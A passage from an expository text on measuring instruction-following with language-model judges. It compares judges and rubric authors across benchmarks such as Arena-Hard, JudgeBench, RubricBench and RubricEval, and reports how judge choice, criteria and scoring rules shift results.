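The choice of judge made a large difference in the original version. Li and colleagues ran the benchmark with four judges and compared each resulting ranking of 20 models with Chatbot Arena's:

| Judge | Separability | Confidence agreement | Rank correlation | Brier score |
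|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87.4% | 90.9% | 93.2% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.1% | 84.8% | 95.2% | 0.064 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 83.7% | 66.7% | 77.0% | 0.170 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.6% | 65.6% | 70.5% | 0.196 |

Separability is the share of model pairs that the benchmark separates, meaning their confidence intervals don't overlap. Confidence agreement gives a pair of models 1 point if the benchmark and Chatbot Arena both separate them and put them in the same order, −1 if the orders conflict and 0 if either can't separate them. The table shows the average. The Brier score measures the error in the benchmark's predicted probability that one model ranks above another, so lower is better.

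All four judges separated the models about equally well, but only two ranked the models much as Chatbot Arena's users did. A judge can therefore give a clear ranking based on preferences that many users don't share. Its confidence intervals won't show this, because they measure only how much its verdicts vary from prompt to prompt.

A judge's own answer can also be wrong. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on 350 pairs of answers to hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. To build the pairs, GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the benchmark kept the questions it got right only some of the time. Each pair has one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, so writing style gives the judge little help. The judge sees every pair in both orders and gets no credit if it contradicts itself or declares a tie both times.

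GPT-4o chose the correct answer in 50.9% of 350 pairs with a plain prompt that asked only for a preference, and in 56.6% with the Arena-Hard prompt, a gain of 20 pairs. The gain was largest in mathematics, where accuracy rose from 66.1% to 75.0%. In coding, accuracy fell from 61.9% to 59.5%, a difference of one pair. The Arena-Hard prompt also asks the judge to analyze both answers, so the judge's own answer may account for only part of the improvement.

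Tan and colleagues describe the result with the plain prompt as no better than random guessing. That is a little harsh, because a judge that tossed a coin separately for each order would be right both times in only a quarter of cases and would get no credit for the rest under their rule. But even 56.6% is a poor result for a judge that people were using to rank models.

They also asked four models to solve the same problems directly. GPT-4o scored 54.6% at solving and 56.6% at judging, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.6% and 64.3%, Llama 3.1 405B 57.7% and 56.9%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro 40.3% and 47.1%. All but Gemini did about as well at both tasks, although checking an answer ought to be easier than finding one, particularly with the correct answer on the page. If a judge can't answer a question, telling it to answer first gives it an unreliable standard to grade against.

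Coding is an exception, because the judges did worse at choosing the correct program than at solving the problems themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% of the coding problems but chose the correct program in only 64.3% of pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 64.3% but chose correctly in only 26.2%. One likely reason is that correct programs can look completely different from one another. A judge can check a number by comparing it with its own answer, but even if it has written a correct program, it has to trace the other program's logic or run it to know whether it works.

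Models have improved since then. Tan and colleagues later added o3-mini, which scored 80.9% with the Arena-Hard prompt at its highest reasoning setting. JudgeBench also tests only whether a judge can recognise a correct answer. Tan and colleagues say that a judge should check whether an answer follows the instruction before checking the facts, but their questions have answer keys and leave little doubt about what the instruction means.

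### Holding the answers fixed and changing the judge

Yorke's study from October 2026 measures how much an Arena-Hard result depends on the judge's setup. It uses the 500 hard prompts from version 2.0, with one fixed answer to each from GPT-4.1 mini and one from the baseline, o3-mini. Yorke chose this pair because its published score was close to 50%, so many of the contests are close. Only the instructions to the judge, GPT-4.1, changed, in three ways:

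- The criteria were either Arena-Hard's own or a set that puts accuracy first. The accuracy-first version doesn't ask the judge to write its own answer.
- The judge either reasoned before giving its verdict or returned only the label.
- The judge either received no description of the task or read a statement that the prompt came from a coding-assistance task. For the mathematics prompts, this statement was false.

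These choices combine into eight setups. Yorke ran the default setup three times and the others twice, all on one day, with the same version of GPT-4.1 and with random sampling turned off. Yorke converted the five possible verdicts to numbers from −2 to 2 and averaged the two orders for each prompt. A positive average is a win for GPT-4.1 mini, a negative one is a loss and zero is a tie. The overall score is the mean of these averages, rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

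Repeated runs of the default setup scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5, but about 21.2% of prompts switched between win, tie and loss from one run to another. To find how much switching a change in the instructions added, Yorke took the share of prompts whose outcome differed between the default and changed setups, then subtracted the average share that switched when each setup was rerun. For the accuracy-first criteria, this is 26.9 − (21.2 + 19.3)/2, or about 6.7 percentage points.

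| Change from the default setup | Change in score | Prompts with a different outcome | Excess over reruns (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding statement | +0.47 | 23.3% | 3.8 |
| Accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 6.7 |
| Accuracy first, coding statement | −0.35 | 28.2% | 7.9 |
| Label only | −4.09 | 41.6% | 28.2 |
| Label only, coding statement | −3.52 | 37.7% | 23.6 |
| Accuracy first, label only | −3.96 | 46.6% | 35.0 |
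| All three changes | −3.71 | 44.3% | 32.0 |

Asking for the label alone had by far the largest effect, mostly because the judge called a tie on 43.5% of prompts instead of 18.5%. This change rarely reversed a winner. The coding statement had a small effect, concentrated in the mathematics prompts, where the statement was false. On the coding prompts, Yorke couldn't distinguish its effect from that of an ordinary rerun.

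Every setup that removes the judge's own answer also changes something else. The accuracy-first setup with reasoning comes closest to isolating the effect of that removal, and it produced nearly the same score as the default, with a modest number of changed outcomes. This suggests that writing an answer first matters less on these prompts than expected, unless the new criteria offset its removal. A judge that has to analyse whether code or a calculation is accurate may solve much of the problem anyway.

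The rerun rates are consistent with this. In setups where the judge reasoned in writing, 17.7% to 21.2% of outcomes changed on a rerun, whether or not it wrote its own answer, compared with 2.0% to 7.0% in the label-only setups. The instability therefore seems to come mostly from the written reasoning rather than from the judge producing a different answer each time. The label-only setups aren't necessarily more accurate, since they are steadier mainly because they repeat a larger number of ties.

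In May 2026, Yorke had also kept the default instructions and replaced the judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the score by only 0.18 points but changed the outcome on 38.3% of prompts, 19.0 percentage points more than rerunning GPT-4.1 did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the score by 3.97 points and changed the outcome on 35.0% of prompts. These runs also differed in software and generation settings, so the change of judge may not explain all of the difference. GPT-4.1's chance-corrected agreement, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.763 with its own reruns, 0.549 with Claude and 0.435 with Gemini.

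The overall score can stay steady because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Between the first two default runs, 56 prompts moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini. This may do little harm when ranking two models, but it can matter on a crowded leaderboard. The three default runs would have placed GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 models. The changes are a much bigger problem for anyone who wants to know whether a model followed a particular instruction, since only 131 of the 496 prompts with complete results (26.4%) kept the same outcome in all 17 GPT-4.1 runs. Two models further apart in ability would probably produce fewer changes.

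Yorke ran both models' programs on the three worked examples in one programming prompt. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three, while o3-mini's passed them all. In May, the default judge gave GPT-4.1 mini a decisive win despite instructions to write its own answer and correct mistakes. The accuracy-first judge, Claude and Gemini all chose o3-mini's program, and a repeat of the default setup in August reversed the May verdict. On three other prompts, both answers passed Yorke's checks, but the judge still named a winner in some setups, and the winner varied by setup.

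Outcomes changed most often where the judge had little initial preference. A rerun changed the outcome for 43.4% of the prompts that the default judge had scored as exact ties, but for only about 5% of those with the clearest winners. Some of the unstable prompts may be ambiguous, with the judge following a different reading each time. Others may be clear but have two answers of nearly equal quality. Yorke points out that ambiguous prompts and an unstable judge would produce the same pattern. Telling them apart would require people to mark which prompts are ambiguous, and the study has no human labels.

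## Splitting an instruction into criteria, and who writes them

In most of the procedures described so far, the judge works out what an instruction requires and evaluates the answers in a single step. In decomposed grading, someone first turns the instruction into a rubric, and the judge then checks the answer against each criterion. Both steps require interpretation, and even a judge that applies every criterion correctly will give a bad verdict if the rubric's author misread the instruction.

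### Counting criteria in InFoBench

*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions about the answers. One instruction is to write ten one-sentence hotel reviews from different customers, five positive and five negative, followed by a two-sentence summary. Its rubric has eight questions, such as whether each review is just one sentence long. Subject experts wrote the rubrics, and a second expert had to agree that each question was clear and covered a single requirement.

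The benchmark's score is the number of criteria met divided by the number of all criteria:

score = Σ r(i, j) / Σ m(i)

Here r(i, j) is 1 if the answer to instruction i meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, m(i) is the number of criteria for instruction i, and the sums run over the whole benchmark. A partly met criterion counts as unmet, so if nine of the ten hotel reviews are one sentence long and the tenth is two, the answer gets 0 for that criterion.

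The formula pools all the criteria, so an instruction with more criteria has more effect on the score. Another InFoBench instruction, which asks for a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews, has only three. A model that meets all three of these and four of the eight for the hotel reviews scores 7/11, or 64%, but it would score 75% if the two instructions counted equally. The harder half of the benchmark contributes 1,560 of the 2,250 questions, so it accounts for 69% of the score.

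Every criterion also counts the same. Three of the eight hotel-review questions concern the summary: whether there is one, whether it has two sentences and whether it captures the main points. An answer without a summary will presumably fail all three, while one whose reviews are all positive loses only one point. A hotel manager might well consider the all-positive reviews a worse mistake. *TOWER* (2024) proposes weighting the same questions using a tree that GPT-4 Turbo builds from each instruction, so the weights depend on how the model relates the requirements to one another.

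Another approach is to write the criteria before the instruction. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds each prompt from a writing task, a product and up to 20 requirements from a fixed list, so nobody has to split it afterwards. Purpura, Wang and colleagues object that InFoBench's criteria are specific to each task, which makes it hard to tell whether a model is good at following instructions or just good at the task. But their list still leaves room for interpretation, since one item asks for varied sentences that create "a compelling rhythm". Chatbot users also don't pick their requests from a list, so a benchmark of real requests still needs someone to split them into criteria.

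### Two rubrics for "like I'm five"

The MT-Bench request to explain economic indicators "like I'm five" shows how much a rubric depends on its author. The table gives a possible rubric for each of the request's two readings and shows the results of applying both to the 64-word plain explanation invented earlier.

| For an adult | Met? | For a five-year-old | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it explain GDP, inflation and unemployment in everyday words? | Yes | Would a five-year-old know all the words? | No |
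| Does it say how the three are connected? | Yes | Is it under 100 words long? | Yes |
| Does it cover both fiscal and monetary policy? | Yes | Does it use familiar things such as toys or sweets? | No |
| Does it include an everyday example? | No | Does it say something true about both prices and jobs? | Yes |
| Total | 3 of 4 | Total | 2 of 4 |

The same answer scores 75% with the adult's rubric and 50% with the five-year-old's. A short version of the toy-car story would score higher with the five-year-old's rubric, where it meets three criteria and misses only the one about jobs. It leaves out unemployment and government policy, so it meets only one criterion in the adult's rubric, the everyday example. The two answers therefore rank in opposite orders under the two rubrics.

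The author still has choices to make after settling on a reading. If the first criterion for adults were split into three, one for each indicator, the plain explanation would meet five of six and score 83%. The criterion about an everyday example is questionable too, because the user never asked for one.

The advantage of a rubric is that anyone can see these choices and object to them. An MT-Bench judge that interpreted the instruction as a request for a bedtime story might give the plain explanation a lower rating, with only the comment that it could be more engaging. The person who wrote the instruction could point out that they are 35 if they saw the second rubric.

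### Models, physicians and annotators as authors

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) used language models to draft the criteria for *WildBench*, whose 1,024 tasks come from logs of real people's conversations with chatbots. For each task, they combined suggestions from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus into a checklist of 5 to 10 questions. They then manually reviewed the questions for clarity and relevance, but could not consult the people who had made the requests.

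One of these people wanted an essay of more than 1,200 words on the effects of the G20 summit. It had to be "beautiful and poetic", with an extensive vocabulary, plenty of data and some references to ancient Indian history. Lin and colleagues print six questions from the checklist, and five follow the request closely. The sixth is whether the essay has a clear and logical structure that makes it easy to understand. Most people probably want that from an essay, but this user didn't mention it, and a poetic style with an extensive vocabulary may make an essay harder to follow.

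WildBench's judge, GPT-4 Turbo, uses the checklist to describe a response's strengths and weaknesses, then gives the response an overall score S from 1 to 10 instead of adding up the answers to the questions. The benchmark converts this to (S − 5) × 2, so that a borderline response gets 0, and averages the results. A pairwise version compares responses with those of three baseline models. In both versions the judge decides how much each criterion matters, so the checklist shows only part of how the judge interprets the instruction. GPT-4 Turbo also helped to write the checklist, and Lin and colleagues added the second model to reduce the influence of any one model's preferences.

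Physicians write the criteria for HealthBench, a medical benchmark. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the benchmarks with human-written rubrics and notes that it covers only medicine. Expert authors can include requirements that the person asking wouldn't think of. Someone who asks which painkiller to take for a sudden, severe headache may not know that the answer should mention when to call an ambulance. A criterion requiring this would reflect what the person needs, which may go well beyond what they meant to ask.

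In *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators wrote only one criterion for each of 273 conversations. Language models first generated the conversations, with one model playing the user. The annotators then edited them and kept only those on which at least three of six leading models failed. In one example, a user looking for a restaurant mentions that his girlfriend has a nut allergy and later asks for dessert recipes to make for her. The annotator's question is whether any of the recipes contain nuts.

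The judge sees only this question and the final response, so the annotator has already connected the allergy to the dessert. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues report that the judge's agreement with experienced raters was 36% when it saw the whole conversation and 93% when it was given such questions. They also say that "yes" always means a pass, which can't be right here, because it would pass only the desserts that contain nuts.

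*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to letting the instruction writer set the criteria. The same annotator wrote each prompt and its rubric, which can have up to 20 criteria, and other people then reviewed the rubric. This should reduce mismatches between what the writer meant and what the rubric requires. But the annotators were writing test prompts for a company, and He and colleagues kept only the prompts on which a model had failed. They also avoided prompts with ambiguous intentions, which makes the rubrics more dependable but excludes the cases where it matters most who writes them.

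| Benchmark | Author of the instructions | Author of the criteria | Criteria per instruction | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InFoBench | Experts and an earlier dataset | Experts | 4.5 on average | Share of all criteria met |
| WildBench | Chatbot users | Two models, with human review | 5–10 | Rating from 1 to 10, or a comparison |
| MultiChallenge | Models, with human editing | Annotators | 1 | Pass or fail |
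| AdvancedIF | Annotators | The same annotators, with review | Up to 20 | Pass only if all are met |

AdvancedIF's pass rule makes its scores look very different from InFoBench's. GPT-5 passed 86.9% of the complex single-turn prompts, which have 7.44 criteria on average. If it met each criterion independently, it would have to meet about 98% of them to get that result. It passed only 72.8% of the conversations that test a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model), which have 9.81 criteria on average. The same calculation gives about 97% for these. Much of the 14-point difference could therefore come from the longer rubrics and the stricter rule, with only a small difference in how often GPT-5 met each criterion.

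### What the gap in RubricBench measures

Zhang and colleagues tested how much it matters who writes the rubric by changing only the rubric. Their benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers, each labeled with the one people preferred. They selected difficult pairs from existing datasets, including some in which the rejected answer was longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. Two annotators independently wrote criteria for each instruction without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer then merged the two lists, keeping only criteria on which there was consensus. Most of the rubrics have four to six criteria.

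Each judge chose between the answers without a rubric, with a rubric written by the same model and with the human rubric. The percentages show how often it chose the answer that people had preferred:

| Judge | Human rubric | Its own rubric | Gap (points) | No rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.3% | 58.0% | 27.3 | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 84.9% | 57.8% | 27.1 | 38.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.7% | 56.4% | 28.3 | 52.0% |
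| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.2% | 59.3% | 24.9 | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.9% | 54.6% | 28.3 | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5% | 60.4% | 22.1 | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.4% | 46.7% | 26.7 | 40.2% |

The gap is the difference between the two rubric columns. Zhang and colleagues report 27.3 for GPT-OSS-120B, but their accuracy figures give 28.3. The low scores without a rubric are partly due to the choice of pairs, on which a judge that favours long or polished answers will often be wrong.

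The gap of about 27 points therefore measures agreement with human preferences. It doesn't directly measure the quality of the rubrics or how well they capture what the instruction writer meant. Still, human-written rubrics predict people's choices far better than model-written ones. A smaller test suggests that the gap has little to do with how well the judge applies the rubrics. On 100 of the pairs, human evaluators chose the preferred answer 92% of the time with human rubrics and 61% with rubrics by Gemini. With Gemini as the judge, accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 83% to 54%.

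Generating more rubrics didn't help the models. GPT-4o mini scored 48.0% when it wrote four rubrics per instruction and 46.8% when it wrote 32. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two criteria picked at random from each human-written rubric.

The size of the gap also depends on the kind of request. With one method of writing and applying rubrics, human criteria raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 74.2% to 85.5% on the pairs that Zhang and colleagues class as instruction following, a gain of 11 points, well short of 27. On safety pairs, accuracy rose from 25.3% to 91.3%. One safety prompt asks for a detailed description of Justin Bieber's headless body. The model's rubric checks for the requested details, while the human rubric requires a refusal. The human rubric may be right about how a chatbot should respond, but it applies a content policy, and the model's rubric is closer to what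 the user asked for. Safety pairs make up only 7% of the benchmark but contribute 4 to 5 points of this judge's overall gap.

In other cases, the human rubric writers had to decide how a response should handle an unclear request. One instruction reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". Under the human rubric, a response should ask for the missing interest rate rather than guess it, so one that assumes 3% loses to one that asks. Under the model's rubric, the calculation wins. Asking is sensible, especially since the user could mean a mortgage. But somebody who wanted a rough idea might prefer a figure based on a stated assumption that they could correct.

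Zhang and colleagues also compared the human rubrics with those from five automatic methods. The automatic methods recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they generated matched nothing in the human rubrics. Zhang and colleagues call this unmatched share a "hallucination rate", which assumes that the human rubrics are complete. They separately had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how necessary each criterion was. It put 17.9% of the model-written criteria and 10.1% of the human ones in the lowest category, for irrelevant or invented requirements. Many of the unmatched criteria are therefore probably reasonable requirements that the human writers considered optional or didn't think of.

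### Missing and unwanted criteria

A rubric can leave out something the writer wanted or include something they never had in mind. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists both problems among nine ways rubrics fail.

Missing criteria are hard to notice because an answer loses no points for them. The user in the MultiChallenge example asked for dessert recipes "with all ingredients listed", but the only question is about nuts. If nut-free answers pass, as is presumably intended, a recipe without a list of ingredients could pass, and so could a reply with no recipes at all. A judge without a rubric would probably mark down both, because it grades the answer as a whole. Splitting an instruction into criteria can therefore drop requirements that even a vague prompt about helpfulness would have covered.

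Unwanted criteria can make a good answer fail. In a RubricBench example, a user asks for Java code that converts every kind of SQL database query into a MongoDB query. The model-written rubric requires a particular software library the user never mentioned and doesn't address whether covering every case is possible. The human-written rubric requires the response to acknowledge that full coverage is impossible and to say which cases the code covers. Using the model-written rubric, the judge preferred an answer that falsely claimed to cover every case.

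How much harm such a criterion does depends on the scoring. An answer that misses only one unwanted criterion out of ten scores 90% in InFoBench but would fail under AdvancedIF's rule. The plain explanation of inflation would also fail under that rule, even with the adult's rubric, because it lacks an everyday example that the rubric requires but nobody asked for.

Weights can reduce the damage if the author knows which criteria matter most. In a weighted rubric, criterion i with weight w(i) has this share of the total:

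s(i) = |w(i)| / Σ |w(k)|

The vertical bars remove minus signs because some rubrics use negative weights to penalise bad behaviour. If all the weights are positive, an answer that fails only criterion i gets 1 − s(i) of the full score. With ten equal weights, an answer can fail the most important criterion and still get 90%. Raising that criterion's weight to half the total would lower the score to 50%.

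Aich and colleagues compared the weights human experts chose for rubrics in GDPval and Terminal-Bench, two benchmarks for AI agents, with a panel's votes on which criteria were essential. The panel consisted of five expert characters played by GPT-5.5. In 10 of 48 rubrics, the criteria it voted less essential tended to have higher weights. Aich and colleagues found from this that experts don't always choose sensible weights, but the result shows human experts disagreeing with experts simulated by a model. Models chose criteria poorly in RubricBench, so the human experts may have been right in some of these cases.

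### Criteria that change once people see answers

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people often don't know what they want until they have read some answers, which is a problem for rubrics written in advance. The researchers watched nine people who build software with language models use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and has the user mark sample answers as good or bad. The supplied prompt instructed GPT-3.5 Turbo to find up to three well-known entities in a tweet, such as people or companies, describe each in a sentence, and not extract hashtags as entities.

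Two participants began with a criterion that all entities should be proper nouns. After seeing how much the answers varied, both wanted to require this of most entities instead. Five of the nine participants reinterpreted criteria in this way, and the same five wanted to add new ones when they found new kinds of mistake. One participant said of the hashtag rule, "I think it's hard to know until you see it". Shankar and colleagues call these changes *criteria drift* and describe a circular problem in which people need criteria to grade answers but work out their criteria by grading.

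That rule also had two readings. If a tweet contained #Nike, one participant wanted the answer to leave out Nike altogether, while another wanted it to include Nike without the # sign. EvalGen gave both the same check, code that looked for the # sign, which suited only the second participant. The first had worked out what they meant only after grading several answers. A written criterion can therefore hide a disagreement just as the original instruction did, but people can at least find the disagreement by comparing their grades.

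The study had only nine participants, and each had at most 40 minutes with the tool. Six kept the supplied prompt, so some of the drift in criteria may have come from people getting to know a task they hadn't written. Someone who really needed the answers might have firmer views from the start. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to whatever the model produced. Drift can also go unrecorded, as when one participant twice marked an answer as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

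These findings make it harder to decide when to write a rubric. Zhang and colleagues hid the answers from their annotators so that nobody could tailor the criteria to a favourite, but this also meant the annotators couldn't learn from the answers what the instruction had left unclear. Someone who reads the answers before writing a rubric may notice a requirement they had all along, or may just come to like something in an answer. Like Grice's speakers who explain themselves afterwards, they may not be able to tell which has happened.

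One compromise is to revise the criteria on a trial batch of answers, freeze them and then grade everything again. Shankar and colleagues point out that teachers do something similar when they update a marking scheme after seeing common mistakes. Regrading with frozen criteria treats all the tested models alike, but a later model may produce a kind of answer that wasn't in the trial batch. Suppose the person who wrote "like I'm five" sees only plain explanations in the trial and writes the adult's rubric. If the next model tells them the story about the toy cars, they may decide that this is what they wanted, although it meets only one of their four criteria.

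## How accurately judges apply written criteria

A judge using a rubric has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. Some criteria require little judgment, such as whether an explanation is under 100 words long. Deciding whether a five-year-old would know all the words requires a good deal more, because the judge needs some idea of which words five-year-olds know.

Judges also misapply criteria that look clear. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, give a condensed example involving a coding assistant. A hidden system prompt tells the assistant never to reveal secrets from a certain file and not to mention this rule to the user. When the user asks for a key from the file, the assistant refuses and explains that the workspace has a strict rule against exposing secrets. The criterion requires the assistant not to quote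 or paraphrase the system prompt. The judge marks the criterion as met because the assistant refused to reveal the key. The refusal is correct, but the explanation reveals the hidden rule, so the answer fails the criterion.

To measure how often this happens, researchers collect verdicts on single criteria, label each one as met or unmet, and compare the judge's verdicts with the labels. This is a *meta-evaluation*, a test of the judge itself. Plain accuracy can mislead if one outcome is much more common than the other, so these tests mostly report balanced accuracy:

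balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of met criteria judged met + share of unmet criteria judged unmet)

If 90 out of 100 criteria are met, a judge that marks every one as met is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%, the same as random guessing.

### RubricEval's easy and hard cases

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,486 such cases, 2,034 easy and 1,452 hard. The instructions and criteria come from six existing benchmarks, including InFoBench, but AdvancedIF supplies 64% of the cases. People wrote or checked all the criteria. The answers come from open models, so the failures are real model mistakes rather than ones planted by a researcher. The judge sees the instruction, the answer and one criterion, and writes a short rationale before its verdict.

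| Judge | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | – | 84.81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.04% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.55% | 75.89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 73.55% |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.28% |
| o3-mini | 87.17% | 70.24% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.87% | 63.85% |
| GPT-4o | 84.41% | 55.97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.65% |

These are balanced accuracies, averaged over four types of instruction. GPT-4o, which many instruction-following benchmarks have used as their judge, did little better than chance on the hard cases. It scored 48.5% on single prompts with several constraints and 49.5% on conversations with a system prompt. Its best result, 68.0%, was on instructions with a logical structure, such as "if the text is in French, translate it first", but that subset has only 110 hard cases.

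How worrying this is depends on how Pan and colleagues chose the cases. They started with 20,685 criteria, each paired with one answer, and had four judge models check every answer against its whole list of criteria at once. They discarded the criteria on which all four agreed. The judges then checked each remaining criterion separately, and those on which they now agreed became the easy subset. Two further models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the judges' rationales for the rest and gave their own verdicts. Pan and colleagues put the cases on which these two agreed in the hard subset and dropped the others.

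Even the easy cases are therefore ones the judges initially disputed, and the hard subset is about 7% of the original criteria. GPT-4o's accuracy on an ordinary rubric is presumably much higher than 56%. But the disputed criteria are the ones most likely to change a model's score when a benchmark changes its judge.

### Labels made by models

Most of these cases have no human label. The correct answer in the hard subset is whatever o3 and DeepSeek-R1 agreed on, and both models also appear in the table as judges. In Pan and colleagues' test, o3's score therefore mostly measures whether it repeats verdicts it has already given, though the first time it also had the other judges' rationales. This probably helps explain why o3 came top, but it can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-R1 had the same advantage and scored 11 points lower.

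Pan and colleagues had also labelled 506 cases by hand while designing the procedure, and those labels give a fairer estimate for o3. When the four judges disagreed, o3 matched the human label in 79.9% of cases, compared with 69.5% for a majority vote of the four judges and 85.4% for the two arbiters' procedure. When the four judges were unanimous, they matched the human label in 96.6% of cases.

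As a final check, two people labelled 160 cases from the finished benchmark, settling their disagreements by discussion. Their labels matched the models' in 136 cases (85.0%). Pan and colleagues consider the models' labels reliable enough to serve as ground truth. But a judge that always agreed with these two people would score only about 85%, roughly what o3 and Gemini 3 Pro scored. The benchmark therefore can't show which of the two is better, or how much either could improve. Label errors are much less likely to account for GPT-4o's score, which is almost 30 points lower.

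When even the arbiters couldn't agree on a case, it was discarded. The judge's task in these cases may have been exceptionally difficult, or the criterion may have had more than one reasonable reading. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they may have excluded some hard cases. A benchmark that uses the original rubrics can't discard such cases, and its judge has to return a verdict on every criterion.

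### The criteria that judges get wrong

Pan and colleagues sorted the criteria into 13 types and reported the plain accuracy of four judges on each. They single out five types as difficult for most judges:

| Type of criterion | Qwen3-235B | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 73.5% | 86.6% | 66.3% | 72.4% |
| Role or persona | 71.1% | 81.6% | 72.0% | 77.6% |
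| Quality requirements | 74.8% | 83.2% | 72.5% | 75.2% |
| Topic scope | 72.9% | 83.5% | 72.9% | 78.4% |
| Format structure | 75.9% | 86.1% | 66.8% | 84.9% |
| All criteria | 77.5% | 86.2% | 71.2% | 81.4% |

Most of these criteria, such as staying on topic, keeping up a persona or completing the task, are matters of degree, so a judge that must answer yes or no has to choose a cut-off that the criterion doesn't supply. Format structure is the exception, since a program could often check it, as IFEval's does.

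The differences are modest, though, and not every judge shares them. GPT-4o was slightly better than its average on criteria about persona and topic scope, and worst on criteria about required order, where it scored 61.3%. GPT-OSS-120B scored 94.7% on the same ordering criteria. Criteria about style and tone sound subjective but were not especially hard for the judges, and all four scored at least 79% on them. Rewriting every criterion to sound more objective would therefore not remove most of the errors.

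### One criterion per call

A judge can check a whole rubric in one reply or take each criterion in a separate call. It can also give its verdicts straight away or write out its reasons first. Pan and colleagues tried all four combinations on a sample of their cases, and report these balanced accuracies:

| Procedure | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric, verdicts only | 60.95% | 63.40% |
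| Whole rubric, reasons first | 69.90% | 70.44% |
| One criterion, verdict only | 68.95% | 75.47% |
| One criterion, reasons first | 77.38% | 82.17% |

Having the judge write reasons added between 7 and 9 points, and having it check each criterion separately added between 7 and 12. Pan and colleagues suggest that a judge checking a whole list at once is more likely to overlook something. But separate checks require more calls. An answer in AdvancedIF's system-prompt conversations, for example, would need about ten instead of one.

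The benchmark favours grading one criterion at a time, however. It includes only cases on which four judges disagreed when they checked the whole rubric at once, and the labels for the easy subset are the verdicts those judges reached when they took one criterion at a time and gave reasons. Pan and colleagues found the same pattern on the hard subset, where the labels come from the arbiters, so the advantage is probably real. But the 12-point gain for GPT-4.1 was measured on criteria that had already caused disagreement under whole-rubric grading, and it would probably be smaller on an ordinary rubric.

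They also measured how much the choice of judge affects a benchmark score. Three judges graded the same set of answers, which the small model Qwen2.5-7B gave to CFBench, a benchmark of instructions with several constraints. When the judges received the whole rubric in one call and gave no reasons, the answers scored 55% with GPT-5.1 and 80% with GPT-4o. When the judges graded one criterion per call and gave reasons first, the three scores ranged from 62% to 74%. That 12-point spread is still large enough to hide a real difference between two tested models. The test also has no human labels, so it can't establish whether the judges moved closer to the right score as they moved closer together.

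### Strict and lenient judges

Two judges can be equally accurate and still give very different scores, because one is strict and the other lenient. If an answer set truly meets a share p of its criteria, the score it receives is on average:

score = p × (share of met criteria judged met) + (1 − p) × (share of unmet criteria wrongly judged met)

A benchmark maker can't predict from balanced accuracy alone how changing the judge will affect scores. For example, if answers meet 80% of their criteria, a lenient judge that recognises 98% of the met criteria and 82% of the unmet ones gives a score of 82% (0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 18%). A strict judge that recognises 82% of the met criteria and 98% of the unmet ones gives 66% (0.8 × 82% + 0.2 × 2%). Both judges have a balanced accuracy of 90%, but their scores differ by 16 points.

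The wording of a judge's prompt can also change how readily the judge accepts answers. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models decide whether the answers to 600 questions were accurate. Prompt design rarely changed how often the judges were right, but detailed prompts lowered their leniency, or tendency to accept answers, by 28.9 percentage points. Switching to another judge could change leniency by as much as 56.1 points. Checking facts is a narrower task than checking whether answers follow instructions, but rewriting a benchmark's judge prompt could shift leniency there too.

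Errors on single criteria matter even more when an answer has to meet all of them. If a judge correctly recognises 95% of met criteria and its errors are independent, it would pass a perfect answer to a ten-criterion prompt only about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). AdvancedIF uses this all-or-nothing rule. On its system-prompt conversations, a judge that wrongly failed 3% of met criteria would give a perfect model about the same pass rate as GPT-5 got.

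### Checking the work of agents

RuVerBench, Peng and colleagues' own benchmark, uses labels made by people rather than models. Each of its 2,458 cases pairs one criterion with the output of an AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a long task. In 1,615 cases the output is a research report, averaging about 7,100 tokens (pieces of words). In the other 843 it is the full record of a coding job, averaging 49,400 tokens. Two groups labelled every case independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. Peng and colleagues then rechecked the disagreements against the evidence. The labelling took about 500 hours.

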